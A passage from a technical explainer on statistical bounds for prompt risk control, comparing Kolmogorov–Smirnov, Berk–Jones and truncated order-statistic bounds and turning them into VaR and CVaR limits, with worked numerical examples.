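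The work grows with the square of the sample size n. At n = 10,000, computing one probability takes 0.15 seconds on a 2019 Intel processor. A validation set of 500 queries needs about 1/400 of that work, so thirty bisection steps finish in a fraction of a second.

This calculation doesn't use the losses, so all prompts with the same n and δ share one list of heights. A company with 25 prompts and 500 queries calculates b_1 to b_500 once, then sorts each prompt's 500 losses and places the heights at that prompt's order statistics. If it divides δ equally among the prompts, they still share one list, calculated at δ/25.

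Zollo and colleagues refer readers to Moscovich's software and their own code for the construction, which their paper does not explain. Generating the responses took substantial computing power, but they note that the risk-control step runs on an ordinary personal computer.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound

With s_i(u) = u − i/n, every height lies the same distance below the sample CDF. If the critical value is −ε, inverting s_i gives

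b_i = i/n − ε, or 0 if that is negative.

G is therefore the sample CDF moved down by ε. The margin ε is set so that, with probability 1 − δ, the sample CDF is nowhere more than ε above the true CDF.

The exact margin for ten queries and δ = 0.05 is 0.369. Applying it to the ten losses from the earlier example gives these heights.

| Loss | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
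|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample CDF | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| b_i | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.131 | 0.231 | 0.331 | 0.431 | 0.531 | 0.631 |

The sample median is 0.08, but the upper bound on the population median is 0.40, the smallest loss at which b_i reaches 0.5. The bound is 1 for every quantile level above 0.631.

Statisticians could calculate ε for small samples long before they had fast algorithms. Birnbaum and Tingey (1951), in *One-Sided Confidence Contours for Probability Distribution Functions*, derived an explicit formula. In modern notation, the probability that the sample CDF exceeds the true CDF by more than ε at some point is

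ε Σ C(n, j) (1 − ε − j/n)^(n−j) (ε + j/n)^(j−1),

where the sum runs over whole numbers j from 0 to n(1 − ε), and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. They tabulated the margins for samples of up to 50, where their exact values closely matched an approximation for large samples by Nikolai Smirnov.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality turns Smirnov's approximation into a guarantee at every sample size. If F_n is the sample CDF, then for any δ up to 1/2,

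P(F_n(x) − F(x) > ε for some x) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives a closed form for the margin:

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a version with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential, so nobody could use it to calculate a margin. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that the constant can be 1, as Z. W. Birnbaum and R. C. McCarty had conjectured in 1958, and cannot be smaller. A band that limits F from both sides needs a constant of 2, which raises the margin from 0.055 to 0.061 at n = 500 and δ = 0.05. Massart's two-sided theorem holds for any distribution function, "continuous or not", according to course notes from MIT.

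Massart's proof is long and technical, but later papers have simplified it. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) also removes the one-sided version's requirement that the failure probability δ be at most one half, though few users would want a larger δ. *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart Inequality* (Le Boudec, 2026) gives a less technical proof of the original result.

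The closed form gives a slightly wider margin than the exact calculation, but the difference soon becomes negligible as the sample size grows. These are the margins at δ = 0.05.

| n | Exact margin | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 0.369 | 0.387 |
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| 500 | 0.054 | 0.055 |

The closed form is also the same as the margin in Hoeffding's bound on the mean, so bounding the entire CDF does not require a wider margin. For losses between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area above the CDF, and moving the CDF down by ε adds at most ε to that area. The resulting bound on the mean is therefore never worse than Hoeffding's X̄ + ε, although other methods give much tighter bounds on the mean than either.

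Snell and colleagues tested how often the bound fails. They fixed one predictor and set δ = 0.05. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 500 validation examples at random and compared G with the CDF of the remaining data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov curve rose above the test CDF at some point in 3.1% of trials on an image task and 2.8% on a task about emotions in Reddit comments. They attribute failure rates below 5% to loss distributions that are better behaved than the worst case. For a bound on the whole CDF with exact critical values, ties among the losses are the likelier reason, because a continuous loss would give a rate of about 5% whatever the shape of its distribution.

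### Two queries, worked by hand

With only two validation queries, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose the heights are b_1 and b_2, with b_1 ≤ b_2. Two independent uniform numbers both lie at or above b_1 with probability (1 − b_1)². From this, subtract the probability that both lie between b_1 and b_2, because then the larger one is too low:

P(U(1) ≥ b_1 and U(2) ≥ b_2) = (1 − b_1)² − (b_2 − b_1)².

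For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, b_1 = 1/2 − ε and b_2 = 1 − ε, with negative values replaced by 0. A margin below 1/2 would put b_2 above 1/2, and both numbers would fall below b_2 at least a quarter of the time. For δ = 0.05, then, ε must be larger than 1/2, which makes b_1 zero. The probability simplifies to 1 − b_2², and setting it equal to 0.95 gives

b_2 = √0.05 ≈ 0.224,  ε ≈ 0.776.

Bisection between 0 and 1 reaches the same answer. A margin of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.75, and a margin of 0.75 gives 0.9375, both too low. A margin of 0.875 gives 0.984, which is more than necessary, so the answer lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Further halvings narrow it down to 0.776.

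If the two losses are 0.10 and 0.30, G is 0 for losses below 0.30, 0.224 for losses from 0.30 up to but not including 1, and 1 at a loss of 1. The company can state, with 95% confidence, that at least 22.4% of queries have a loss of 0.30 or less. For higher quantiles, it can state only that they are at most 1. G does not rise at 0.10 because b_1 = 0.

Other choices of b_1 and b_2 are possible. Raising b_1 to 0.01 while keeping the probability at 0.95 requires (b_2 − 0.01)² = 0.99² − 0.95, which lowers b_2 to about 0.183. This small increase in the bound at the lower loss considerably reduces the bound at the higher loss.

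The same example shows the effect of ties. For a continuous loss, the bound fails when both ranks are below 0.224, which happens with probability exactly 5%. For a pass/fail loss, the bound can fail only if both queries pass and the true pass rate is below 22.4%. If the pass rate is 20%, both queries pass and the bound fails in 4% of samples. If the pass rate is 30%, the bound never fails.

### Why a constant margin is wasteful in the tail

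At n = 500 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.055, so the largest height, b_500, is about 0.945. For any quantile above that level, the only upper bound is the largest possible loss, even if all 500 observed losses were small. The next table compares the order statistic that bounds each quantile with the one that suffices when the company needs to bound only that quantile.

| Level β | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, all levels at once | Binomial bound, this level only |
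|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 278th smallest | 269th |
| 0.9 | 478th | 462nd |
| 0.925 | 490th | 473rd |
| 0.95 | Largest possible loss | 484th |
| 0.99 | Largest possible loss | 499th |

Covering every level at once necessarily loosens the bound, but at the median only by nine positions in the sorted losses. At levels of 0.95 and above, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound is just the largest possible loss, although the data clearly contain information about these quantiles. CVaR at 0.95 averages only these quantiles, so its bound is also the largest possible loss.

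This happens because the margin is constant while the sampling error varies. The sample CDF at x has a variance of F(x)(1 − F(x))/n, which is largest at the median and shrinks towards both ends. With 500 queries, its standard deviation is 0.022 at the median, 0.0097 at the 95th percentile and 0.0044 at the 99th. A margin of 0.055 is therefore 2.4 standard deviations at the median, 5.6 at the 95th percentile and 12.3 at the 99th. Failures of the curve near the centre therefore account for nearly all of the permitted failure probability δ.

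The bound is much looser than necessary at the largest loss. It requires F(X(500)) to be at least 0.945, which fails only if all 500 ranks are below 0.945. The probability of that is less than one in a trillion. If the company allocated all of δ to this one order statistic, it could raise the height to 0.994.

Moscovich and colleagues describe the same weakness in statistical testing. The largest deviation between the sample CDF and the true CDF tends to occur near the centre, and it can mask a smaller but statistically significant deviation in the tail.

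For the largest observed loss to bound the 95th percentile at δ = 0.05, the closed-form Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound needs 600 queries, whereas the binomial method needs 59. For the 99th percentile, they need about 15,000 and 299. The required number of queries grows with the square of 1/(1 − β) for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, but roughly linearly in 1/(1 − β) for the binomial method.

Snell and colleagues' results on MS-COCO, a set of photographs labelled with the objects in them, show the same pattern. They chose among 500 settings of a classifier using 500 validation images, and divided δ = 0.05 by 500 to cover all the settings. That raises ε to about 0.096, so the bound on the 90th percentile is the third-largest of the 500 losses. On average the bound was 0.287, while the actual 90th-percentile loss of the chosen setting was 0.150. The closed-form margin gave the same two figures. The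 binomial method, which at δ/500 uses roughly the 27th-largest loss, gave a bound of 0.166 and led to a setting with an actual 90th-percentile loss of 0.132.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound remains reasonable for quantiles near the middle of the distribution. Zollo and colleagues use it for a median, but they use the Berk–Jones bound for the 92.5th percentile. The Berk–Jones bound adjusts the margin at each order statistic to how much the CDF's value there varies between samples.

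## The Berk–Jones bound and its truncated forms

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound lowers the sample CDF by the same margin everywhere, so nearly all of the permitted failure probability δ goes to the middle of the distribution. The Berk–Jones bound instead gives every order statistic the same probability of failure, so its margins are wider where ranks vary more.

### The distribution of each rank

The population ranks of the sorted losses behave like n sorted uniform numbers, U(1) to U(n). The i-th of these is at most u exactly when at least i of the n numbers are at most u. Each number is at most u with probability u, independently of the others, so the binomial distribution gives

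p_i(u) = P(U(i) ≤ u) = Σ C(n, j) u^j (1 − u)^(n−j),

where the sum runs from j = i to n. This is the CDF of the Beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1, written Beta(i, n − i + 1). Standard statistical software computes both it and its inverse. It is simplest at the two ends, where p_n(u) = uⁿ and p_1(u) = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

With 500 queries, the standard deviation of the rank is 0.022 for the 250th smallest loss and 0.002 for the largest. Dümbgen and Wellner's *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) uses a well-known construction that explains the difference. For 500 losses, the construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 501 gaps proportional to independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The 500 points between the gaps are distributed exactly like 500 sorted uniform random numbers. The largest point varies little because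 it is 1 minus the last gap, and a single gap is nearly always tiny. The position of the 250th point depends on how the first 250 gaps compare with the other 251, so many small deviations can add up.

The same construction shows that points at neighbouring ranks tend to be high or low together. The 250th and 251st points differ by only one gap, so if one is unusually low, the other almost certainly is too.

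### Bounding a single order statistic

If the company wants a height for only the i-th order statistic, it can use the whole of δ there and set b_i to the δ quantile of Beta(i, n − i + 1), the value of u at which p_i(u) = δ. The rank then falls below b_i with probability exactly δ. For the largest of 500 losses and δ = 0.05, solving u⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives the earlier figure of 0.994.

This is another form of the binomial bound on one quantile. To bound Q(β), the company takes the smallest i for which b_i is at least β. Snell and colleagues call the method "Order Stats" and describe it as a Berk–Jones statistic that uses only one order statistic.

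### The exact Berk–Jones statistic

To cover all n order statistics at once, the one-sided Berk–Jones statistic converts each rank into its own Beta probability and takes the smallest:

M = min over i of p_i(U(i)).

A value of p_i(U(i)) near zero means that U(i) is surprisingly low for its rank. The conversion puts all the ranks on the same scale, so a value of 0.001 or less is as unlikely for the largest loss as for the median.

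In the general recipe, s_i(u) = p_i(u). The height b_i is therefore the quantile of Beta(i, n − i + 1) at the critical value s_δ. Bisection with Moscovich's algorithm finds s_δ. Each b_i is wrong with probability s_δ, and the probability that at least one is wrong is δ.

Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner (2016), in *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels*, define the local level of a height as the probability that this particular height is wrong. The Berk–Jones bound has the same local level at every height. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound at δ = 0.05, the local level is about 0.7% at the median in large samples and falls towards zero at the ends.

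The critical value lies between δ/n and δ. The lower limit follows from a union bound. The probability that any of n heights is wrong is at most the sum of their local levels, so setting each local level to δ/n is always safe. The upper limit holds because no single height may fail with probability greater than δ.

For 500 queries and δ = 0.05, the union bound gives each order statistic a level of δ/n = 0.0001. Gontscharuk and colleagues calculated the exact critical value as 0.00145, which is more than 14 times as high. The union bound is so much stricter because bounds at neighbouring ranks tend to fail together, and it counts the same failure many times. With the exact value, covering all 500 order statistics requires the same level per bound as a Bonferroni correction for only about 34 separate bounds.

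| n | δ/n | Exact critical value | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.00246 | 0.00365 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 0.00145 | 0.00226 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00122 | 0.00192 |

The last column comes from the formula −ln(1 − δ) / (2 ln n · ln ln n), which is correct in the limit as n goes to infinity. Its values are more than 45% too high at all three sample sizes. A critical value that is too high raises every height, so a bound computed with the formula would fail with probability greater than δ.

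### The gain at high quantiles

The Berk–Jones height at the largest of 500 losses solves u⁵⁰⁰ = s_δ. The union bound alone guarantees a height of at least 0.981, and the exact critical value gives 0.987, which is about 0.013 below the sample CDF. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov height is 0.945, a margin of 0.055. The Berk–Jones margin is 0.036 at the 475th loss and 0.067 at the 250th, where it is slightly wider than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin.

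The next table adds the Berk–Jones bound to the earlier comparison at n = 500 and δ = 0.05. Each entry is the order statistic that bounds the quantile, so a lower position means a tighter bound.

| Level β | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Berk–Jones | Binomial bound, this level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 278th smallest | 284th | 269th |
| 0.9 | 478th | 470th | 462nd |
| 0.925 | 490th | 480th | 473rd |
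| 0.95 | Largest possible loss | 489th | 484th |
| 0.99 | Largest possible loss | Largest possible loss | 499th |

Switching from Kolmogorov–Smirnov to Berk–Jones lowers the bound at the 95th percentile from the largest possible loss to the 12th-largest observed loss. That is five positions looser than a bound that covers only that percentile. At the median, Berk–Jones is six positions looser than Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Kolmogorov–Smirnov is slightly tighter between roughly the 20th and 80th percentiles, and Berk–Jones is tighter outside that range. Gontscharuk and colleagues found the same pattern at n = 100, where Berk–Jones was slightly worse in the centre and considerably better in the tails.

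With 500 queries, Berk–Jones still cannot use the largest observed loss to bound the 99th percentile, because 0.987 is less than 0.99. Doing so takes about 660 queries, compared with about 15,000 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. For the 95th percentile, Berk–Jones needs about 120 queries and Kolmogorov–Smirnov about 600.

The advantage grows with the sample size. Near the ends, the width of a Berk–Jones band shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln ln n)/n, while the width of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov band shrinks in proportion to 1/√n everywhere (*Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands*, 2025). With 50,000 queries, the margin at the largest loss is at most 0.0003 for Berk–Jones and 0.0055 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) describes the Berk–Jones bound as typically much tighter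 than the closed-form Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, which is fair for the upper quantiles of a reasonably large sample but not in general.

### Two queries and ten queries

With two queries, the critical value needs only a few lines of arithmetic. The Beta probabilities are p_1(u) = 1 − (1 − u)² and p_2(u) = u², so for a trial critical value s the heights are

b_1 = 1 − √(1 − s),  b_2 = √s.

Both ranks clear their heights with probability (1 − b_1)² − (b_2 − b_1)², as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov calculation. Here (1 − b_1)² equals 1 − s, so the failure probability is s + (b_2 − b_1)², which must equal 0.05. Trying s = 0.025 gives 0.046, which is too low, and s = 0.03 gives 0.055, which is too high. The answer is about 0.027, and the heights are

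b_1 ≈ 0.014,  b_2 ≈ 0.165.

With two queries, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound has height 0 at the smaller loss and 0.224 at the larger. Although this bound is known for its weak tails, it is higher than Berk–Jones at the larger loss because it uses all of the failure probability δ there. Berk–Jones divides δ between the two losses and is higher at the smaller one, so neither bound is better everywhere.

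This is still true with ten queries. The critical value is about 0.0079, and the ten losses used earlier get these heights.

| Loss | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.131 | 0.231 | 0.331 | 0.431 | 0.531 | 0.631 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.209 | 0.286 | 0.376 | 0.482 | 0.617 |

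Berk–Jones is higher at the five smallest losses and lower at the five largest. Its height at the loss of 0.40 is 0.482, just short of one half, so the bound on the median rises from 0.40 to 0.85. With 20 queries, Berk–Jones is instead higher at the largest loss, at least 0.741 against about 0.735.

### Why not divide by the standard deviation?

A more obvious way to fix the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound would be to measure each deviation in standard deviations. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin proposed such a statistic, called higher criticism, in 2004 to detect a few unusual values among many ordinary ones. It divides i/n − U(i) by √(U(i)(1 − U(i))/n) and takes the largest result.

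Standard deviations are comparable only between distributions of similar shape, but ranks near the middle are close to normally distributed, while the smallest and largest are heavily skewed. With 500 queries and δ = 0.05, Gontscharuk and colleagues' cut-off for this statistic is 4.734 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds that about once in a million draws, but the smallest of 500 ranks exceeds it 4% of the time, because the rank can be very close to zero, which makes the divisor tiny.

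The smallest loss therefore accounts for most of the 5%, although it has almost no bearing on the upper quantiles. As a result, the remaining heights have to be low. The height at the largest of the 500 losses is 0.957, only slightly above the Kolmogorov–Smirnov height of 0.945. At this sample size, higher criticism gives higher heights than Berk–Jones only for the four smallest losses.

Moscovich and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used the two-sided versions of these statistics to test whether 100 values came from a standard normal distribution. When the true distribution had a different variance, which mainly affects the tails, Berk–Jones detected the difference most often and higher criticism performed poorly. When the mean was shifted, Berk–Jones did about as well as Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

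### Two statistics called Berk–Jones

Robert Berk and Douglas Jones defined the exact statistic M in 1979, under the name "minimum level attained". Computing the tails of a Beta distribution was hard at the time, so they also proposed an approximation. For ranks below i/n, the approximation replaces p_i(u) with exp(−nK(i/n, u)), where

K(a, u) = a ln(a/u) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − u)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are those of two coin flips, one landing heads with probability a and the other with probability u.

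The approximation became known as "the Berk–Jones statistic", and the exact version received far less attention. Moscovich and colleagues note that several groups later proposed tests or confidence bands equivalent to the exact statistic, apparently unaware that it already existed. They argue that modern computers make the approximation unnecessary. The older usage continues in, for example, *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands*, which uses the name for a modified statistic based on K, whereas Snell and colleagues use it for the exact statistic, as this section does.

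The two versions give different heights. For the largest loss, exp(−nK) equals uⁿ, so the approximation is exact. Near the median of 500 losses, where the exact probability is 0.00145, the approximation gives about 0.010, about seven times too high. Using the same cut-off for every order statistic therefore gives the largest loss a local level about seven times that of the median. The bound is still valid if its critical value comes from an exact calculation, but it does not divide the failure probability equally among the order statistics. In Moscovich and colleagues' simulations, the one-sided versions had similar power to detect a small contaminated fraction of the sample, so the choice probably makes little practical difference.

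### Lower bounds from the same heights

Measures such as the Gini coefficient and gaps between groups also require lower bounds on the quantiles, and hence an upper bound on the CDF. Deng and colleagues obtain it from the heights already calculated. If U is uniform, so is 1 − U, so the largest values in a uniform sample behave like the smallest ones subtracted from 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population with a loss strictly below X(i) is therefore at most 1 − b_(n+1−i), for every i. In the example with ten losses, this gives an upper bound of 38.3% on the share of queries with a loss below 0.02, the smallest one observed.

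The upper and lower bounds can fail on different samples, so a company that needs both should calculate the heights at δ/2. This is only slightly conservative. Moscovich and colleagues proved that if each bound fails with probability q, the chance that at least one fails is between 2q − q² and 2q, which for q = 0.025 is between 4.94% and 5%.

### Dropping the lower order statistics

A company that wants to limit CVaR at 0.9 doesn't need a bound on the median, yet the Berk–Jones statistic gives the 250th loss the same local level as the 490th. Snell and colleagues' truncated statistics drop the order statistics that don't matter for the chosen measure, so the remaining ones can have higher local levels.

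The one-sided version, for all quantile levels from β_min upwards, keeps only the k-th order statistic and those above it:

M_k = min over i from k to n of p_i(U(i)).

This fits the general recipe if we set s_i(u) = 1 for every i below k. These scores never bring the minimum below the critical value, and the corresponding heights are zero.

Increasing k removes terms from the minimum, which cannot make it smaller. The critical value therefore cannot fall, and each remaining height stays the same or rises. In the example with two queries, k = 2 leaves only the larger loss. The critical value becomes 0.05, and the top height rises from 0.165 to √0.05 ≈ 0.224, the same as for Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

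Snell and colleagues choose the smallest k for which b_k, calculated with the critical value for that same k, is at least β_min. With a smaller k, the first remaining height would be below β_min and would use up failure probability without improving the bound. If k is too large, that height is well above β_min, and the bound on Q(β_min) is a higher loss than necessary.

Bisection finds the smallest k for which b_k is at least β_min, because b_k rises with k. It rises both because a later order statistic has a higher rank and because dropping another one raises the critical value. Each step computes the critical value and b_k for the k halfway through the remaining range, then moves to smaller k if b_k is at least β_min and to larger k otherwise. Nine steps are enough for 500 queries, and each includes its own bisection for the critical value.

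For the ten losses and β_min = 0.5, the search cannot stop at k = 8. The eighth rank is below 0.5 with probability 5.5%, so b_8 would be too low even if all of δ were allotted to it. At k = 9, the critical value is about 0.031 and the two remaining heights are 0.571 and 0.707. The search stops there because 0.571 is above 0.5. The bound on the median returns to 0.40, and both heights are now above the Kolmogorov–Smirnov ones.

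With 500 queries and β_min = 0.95, truncation allows the 488th loss to bound the 95th percentile, while the full statistic uses the 489th. A union bound shows this. Setting k = 488 leaves 13 order statistics, so each can have a local level of 0.05/13, or about 0.0038. The rank of the 488th loss is below 0.95 with probability 0.0026, which is less than 0.0038, so its height is above 0.95 and it bounds the 95th percentile. The exact critical value may allow a slightly smaller k, but not one below 484, because the binomial bound for the 95th percentile alone uses the 484th loss.

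### Dropping the upper ones as well

The VaR-interval from β_min to β_max ignores every quantile above β_max. For this measure, the two-sided truncated statistic also drops the order statistics above the ℓ-th:

M_(k,ℓ) = min over i from k to ℓ of p_i(U(i)).

Snell and colleagues first find k as in the one-sided case. They then take the smallest ℓ for which b_ℓ, calculated with the critical value for that k and ℓ, is at least β_max. Removing the upper order statistics can only raise the critical value, so b_k remains at or above β_min and the heights still cover the whole interval. Above X(ℓ), the lower bound G stays at b_ℓ until the largest possible loss, where it rises to 1.

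Suppose the company with ten losses cares only about levels from 0.5 to 0.6. As before, k is 9. If ℓ is also 9, only one order statistic remains, so we can use all of δ for it. This gives a height of 0.606, which is enough to cover the interval. The table compares the heights at the three largest losses under each method.

| Method | Loss 0.20 | Loss 0.40 | Loss 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.431 | 0.531 | 0.631 |
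| Berk–Jones, all order statistics | 0.376 | 0.482 | 0.617 |
| One-sided truncation, levels from 0.5 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.707 |
| Two-sided truncation, levels 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.606 | 0.606 |

When k and ℓ are equal, the two-sided statistic gives the single-order-statistic bound. The selection rule does not always find the best version of this bound, because it fixes k before it drops the upper order statistics and raises the critical value. With the higher critical value, a smaller k might be enough for a very narrow interval. The difference is at most a few positions. At n = 500 and β = 0.9, k lies between 462, the position for the binomial bound, and 470, the position for the full Berk–Jones bound.

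### Why truncation is valid

The company chooses k and ℓ from n, δ and the target levels, all of which it knows before running any queries. It therefore discards no losses on the basis of their values, which would usually invalidate a statistical guarantee. The heights are still fixed in advance, and the critical value ensures that the ranks from k to ℓ all clear their heights with probability at least 1 − δ. Any rank with a height of zero always clears it. The earlier proof therefore applies without change, including its treatment of tied losses.

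The guarantee would be weaker if the company chose the truncation after seeing the losses. With two queries, it could keep only the larger loss, with a height of 0.224, or only the smaller one, with a height of 0.025. Either choice fails with probability 5% if the company makes it in advance. But at least one of the two heights is wrong with probability 8.9%, so a company that picks the more favourable one after seeing the losses can guarantee only that its failure probability is at most 8.9%.

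In the trials that Snell and colleagues used to check the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, these curves rose above the test CDF at the following rates.

| Bound | Image task | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| One-sided truncation | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Two-sided truncation | 4.1% | 4.3% |

All six rates are below 5%, and the rates for the truncated bounds are closer to it. Ties are again a plausible reason. When many losses share a value, most of their heights have almost no chance of being wrong, so the failure probability allotted to those heights in the full statistic goes largely unused. Truncation removes some of those heights and reallocates their failure probability to the remaining ones.

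### What truncation costs

The truncated bound is valid at every quantile level but useful only in the range it targets. At every level below β_min, the upper bound on the quantile is X(k), the first loss with a positive height. In the example with ten losses, one-sided truncation improves the bound on the median from 0.85 to 0.40 but worsens the bound on the 10th percentile from 0.08 to 0.40. With 500 queries and β_min = 0.95, the bound on the median would be one of the 17 largest losses.

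Two-sided truncation also leaves quantiles above b_ℓ with no bound except the largest possible loss, so a curve built for a VaR-interval gives a poor bound on CVaR. A company that may later have to report other measures is better off with the full Berk–Jones bound, or with one-sided truncation if those measures all concern the upper tail.

The possible gain is also limited. With 500 queries, the full statistic gives the bound a height of 0.987 at the largest loss, and no truncation that keeps that loss can raise it above 0.994, the value for that order statistic alone. Truncation can therefore cut the share of queries that might have the largest possible loss from 1.3% to as little as 0.6%. The reduction matters most for CVaR, which gives those queries a large weight. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, the truncated bounds were the tightest for both CVaR and the VaR-interval.

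## Turning the quantile bound into a bound on VaR or CVaR

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Berk–Jones and truncated bounds all give a step function G that lies on or below the loss CDF F. To compare a prompt with a limit α, the company needs a single number, which it gets by calculating the risk measure as if G were the true loss CDF.

### Why the risk under G is an upper bound

Let B(p) be the smallest loss at which G reaches p. Snell and colleagues prove that if F ≥ G everywhere, then for every weight function ψ in the family

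∫₀¹ ψ(p) Q(p) dp ≤ ∫₀¹ ψ(p) B(p) dp.

The left side is the prompt's true risk and the right side is its risk under G. The proof has three steps:

- The earlier argument for inverting a CDF lower bound gives Q(p) ≤ B(p) at every level p.
- Multiply both sides by ψ(p). The inequality keeps its direction because ψ(p) is not negative.
- Integrate over all p from 0 to 1.

The bound on the risk holds whenever F ≥ G everywhere. That condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound does too.

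The second step fails if a weight is negative. Suppose a company wants to limit the gap between the 90th percentile and the median, which puts a weight of −1 on the median. The true values are 0.30 and 0.10, so the gap is 0.20. Valid upper bounds on the two quantiles might be 0.35 and 0.25. Subtracting them gives 0.10, half the true gap, because the bound on the median is looser than the bound on the 90th percentile. The proof doesn't use the other condition on the weights, that they integrate to 1.

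The same reasoning covers some measures outside the family, as long as raising the losses never lowers the measure. Budde and colleagues use it for entropic risk, which averages an exponential function of the loss, so that large losses count for more, and then takes a logarithm to return to the original scale.

### A weighted sum of the sorted losses

No numerical integration is necessary, because B takes at most n + 1 values. With b_0 = 0, B(p) equals X(i) for p above b_(i−1) and up to b_i, and it equals the largest possible loss, x_max, for p above b_n. The integral is therefore a finite sum:

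bound = w_1 X(1) + w_2 X(2) + … + w_n X(n) + w_(n+1) x_max.

The weight w_i is the integral of ψ from b_(i−1) to b_i, and the last weight is its integral from b_n to 1.

| Risk measure | Weight on X(i) | Weight on x_max |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | b_i − b_(i−1) | 1 − b_n |
| VaR at β | 1 for the first i with b_i ≥ β, otherwise 0 | 1 if b_n < β, otherwise 0 |
| CVaR at β | Part of the step from b_(i−1) to b_i that lies above β, divided by 1 − β | Part of the range from b_n to 1 that lies above β, divided by 1 − β |
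| VaR-interval from β₁ to β₂ | Part of the step between β₁ and β₂, divided by β₂ − β₁ | Part of the range from b_n to 1 between β₁ and β₂, divided by β₂ − β₁ |

For VaR, the company takes the smallest loss whose height is at least β. The weights, like the heights, do not depend on the losses, so all prompts can share one list of weights.

For CVaR, rearranging the sum gives a form that is easier to interpret. If X(n+1) stands for x_max,

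CVaR bound = x_max − [ Σ (X(i+1) − X(i)) (b_i − β)₊ ] / (1 − β),

where (b_i − β)₊ is b_i − β or zero, whichever is larger. The bound starts at the largest possible loss, and only heights above β can lower it. If no height exceeds β, the bound stays at x_max whatever the losses were.

With the closed-form Kolmogorov–Smirnov heights, this CVaR bound is one that Thomas and Learned-Miller published in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019), three years before quantile risk control. They found it significantly tighter than the best earlier bound in most of their tests, though it can be looser in some cases. For CVaR, Snell and colleagues therefore mainly contributed better heights and the use of one curve for many risk measures.

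*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) restates such bounds in terms of CVaR itself. For a Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin ε smaller than 1 − β, let λ = ε/(1 − β). Then

CVaR bound = λ x_max + (1 − λ) × (sample CVaR at level β + ε).

The CVaR bound is a weighted average of the largest possible loss, x_max, and the mean of the largest observed losses. At β = 0.9, a margin of 0.05 already puts half the weight on x_max.

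*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a cruder method, which adds λ to the sample CVaR when losses lie between 0 and 1. The resulting bound is never lower than the mixture, because it adds the full penalty for the missing tail without removing the observed losses that the penalty replaces.

### One hundred losses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has a loss of 0.02 on 80 of 100 validation queries, 0.2 on 15 and 0.6 on 5. The largest possible loss is 1 and δ = 0.05. The worst fifth of the sample is the 15 losses of 0.2 and the 5 of 0.6, so the sample CVaR at 0.8 is (15 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.6) / 20 = 0.30. The sample VaR at 0.9 is 0.2.

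The closed-form Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin is √(ln 20 / 200), or about 0.122. The Berk–Jones critical value at this sample size is 0.00246. Tied losses all get the largest of their heights, so G has only three steps before it reaches 1.

| Loss | Sample CDF | Kolmogorov–Smirnov height | Berk–Jones height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
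| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

To bound VaR at 0.9, the company looks for the smallest loss whose height is at least 0.9. Under Kolmogorov–Smirnov, no observed loss reaches that height, so the bound is 1. Under Berk–Jones, a loss of 0.6 is the first to reach it, with a height of 0.942, so VaR at 0.9 is at most 0.6.

CVaR at 0.8 averages B over levels from 0.8 to 1. For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, B is 0.2 up to level 0.828, 0.6 up to 0.878 and 1 above that:

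(0.028 × 0.2 + 0.050 × 0.6 + 0.122 × 1) / 0.2 ≈ 0.79.

For Berk–Jones, the steps end at 0.856 and 0.942:

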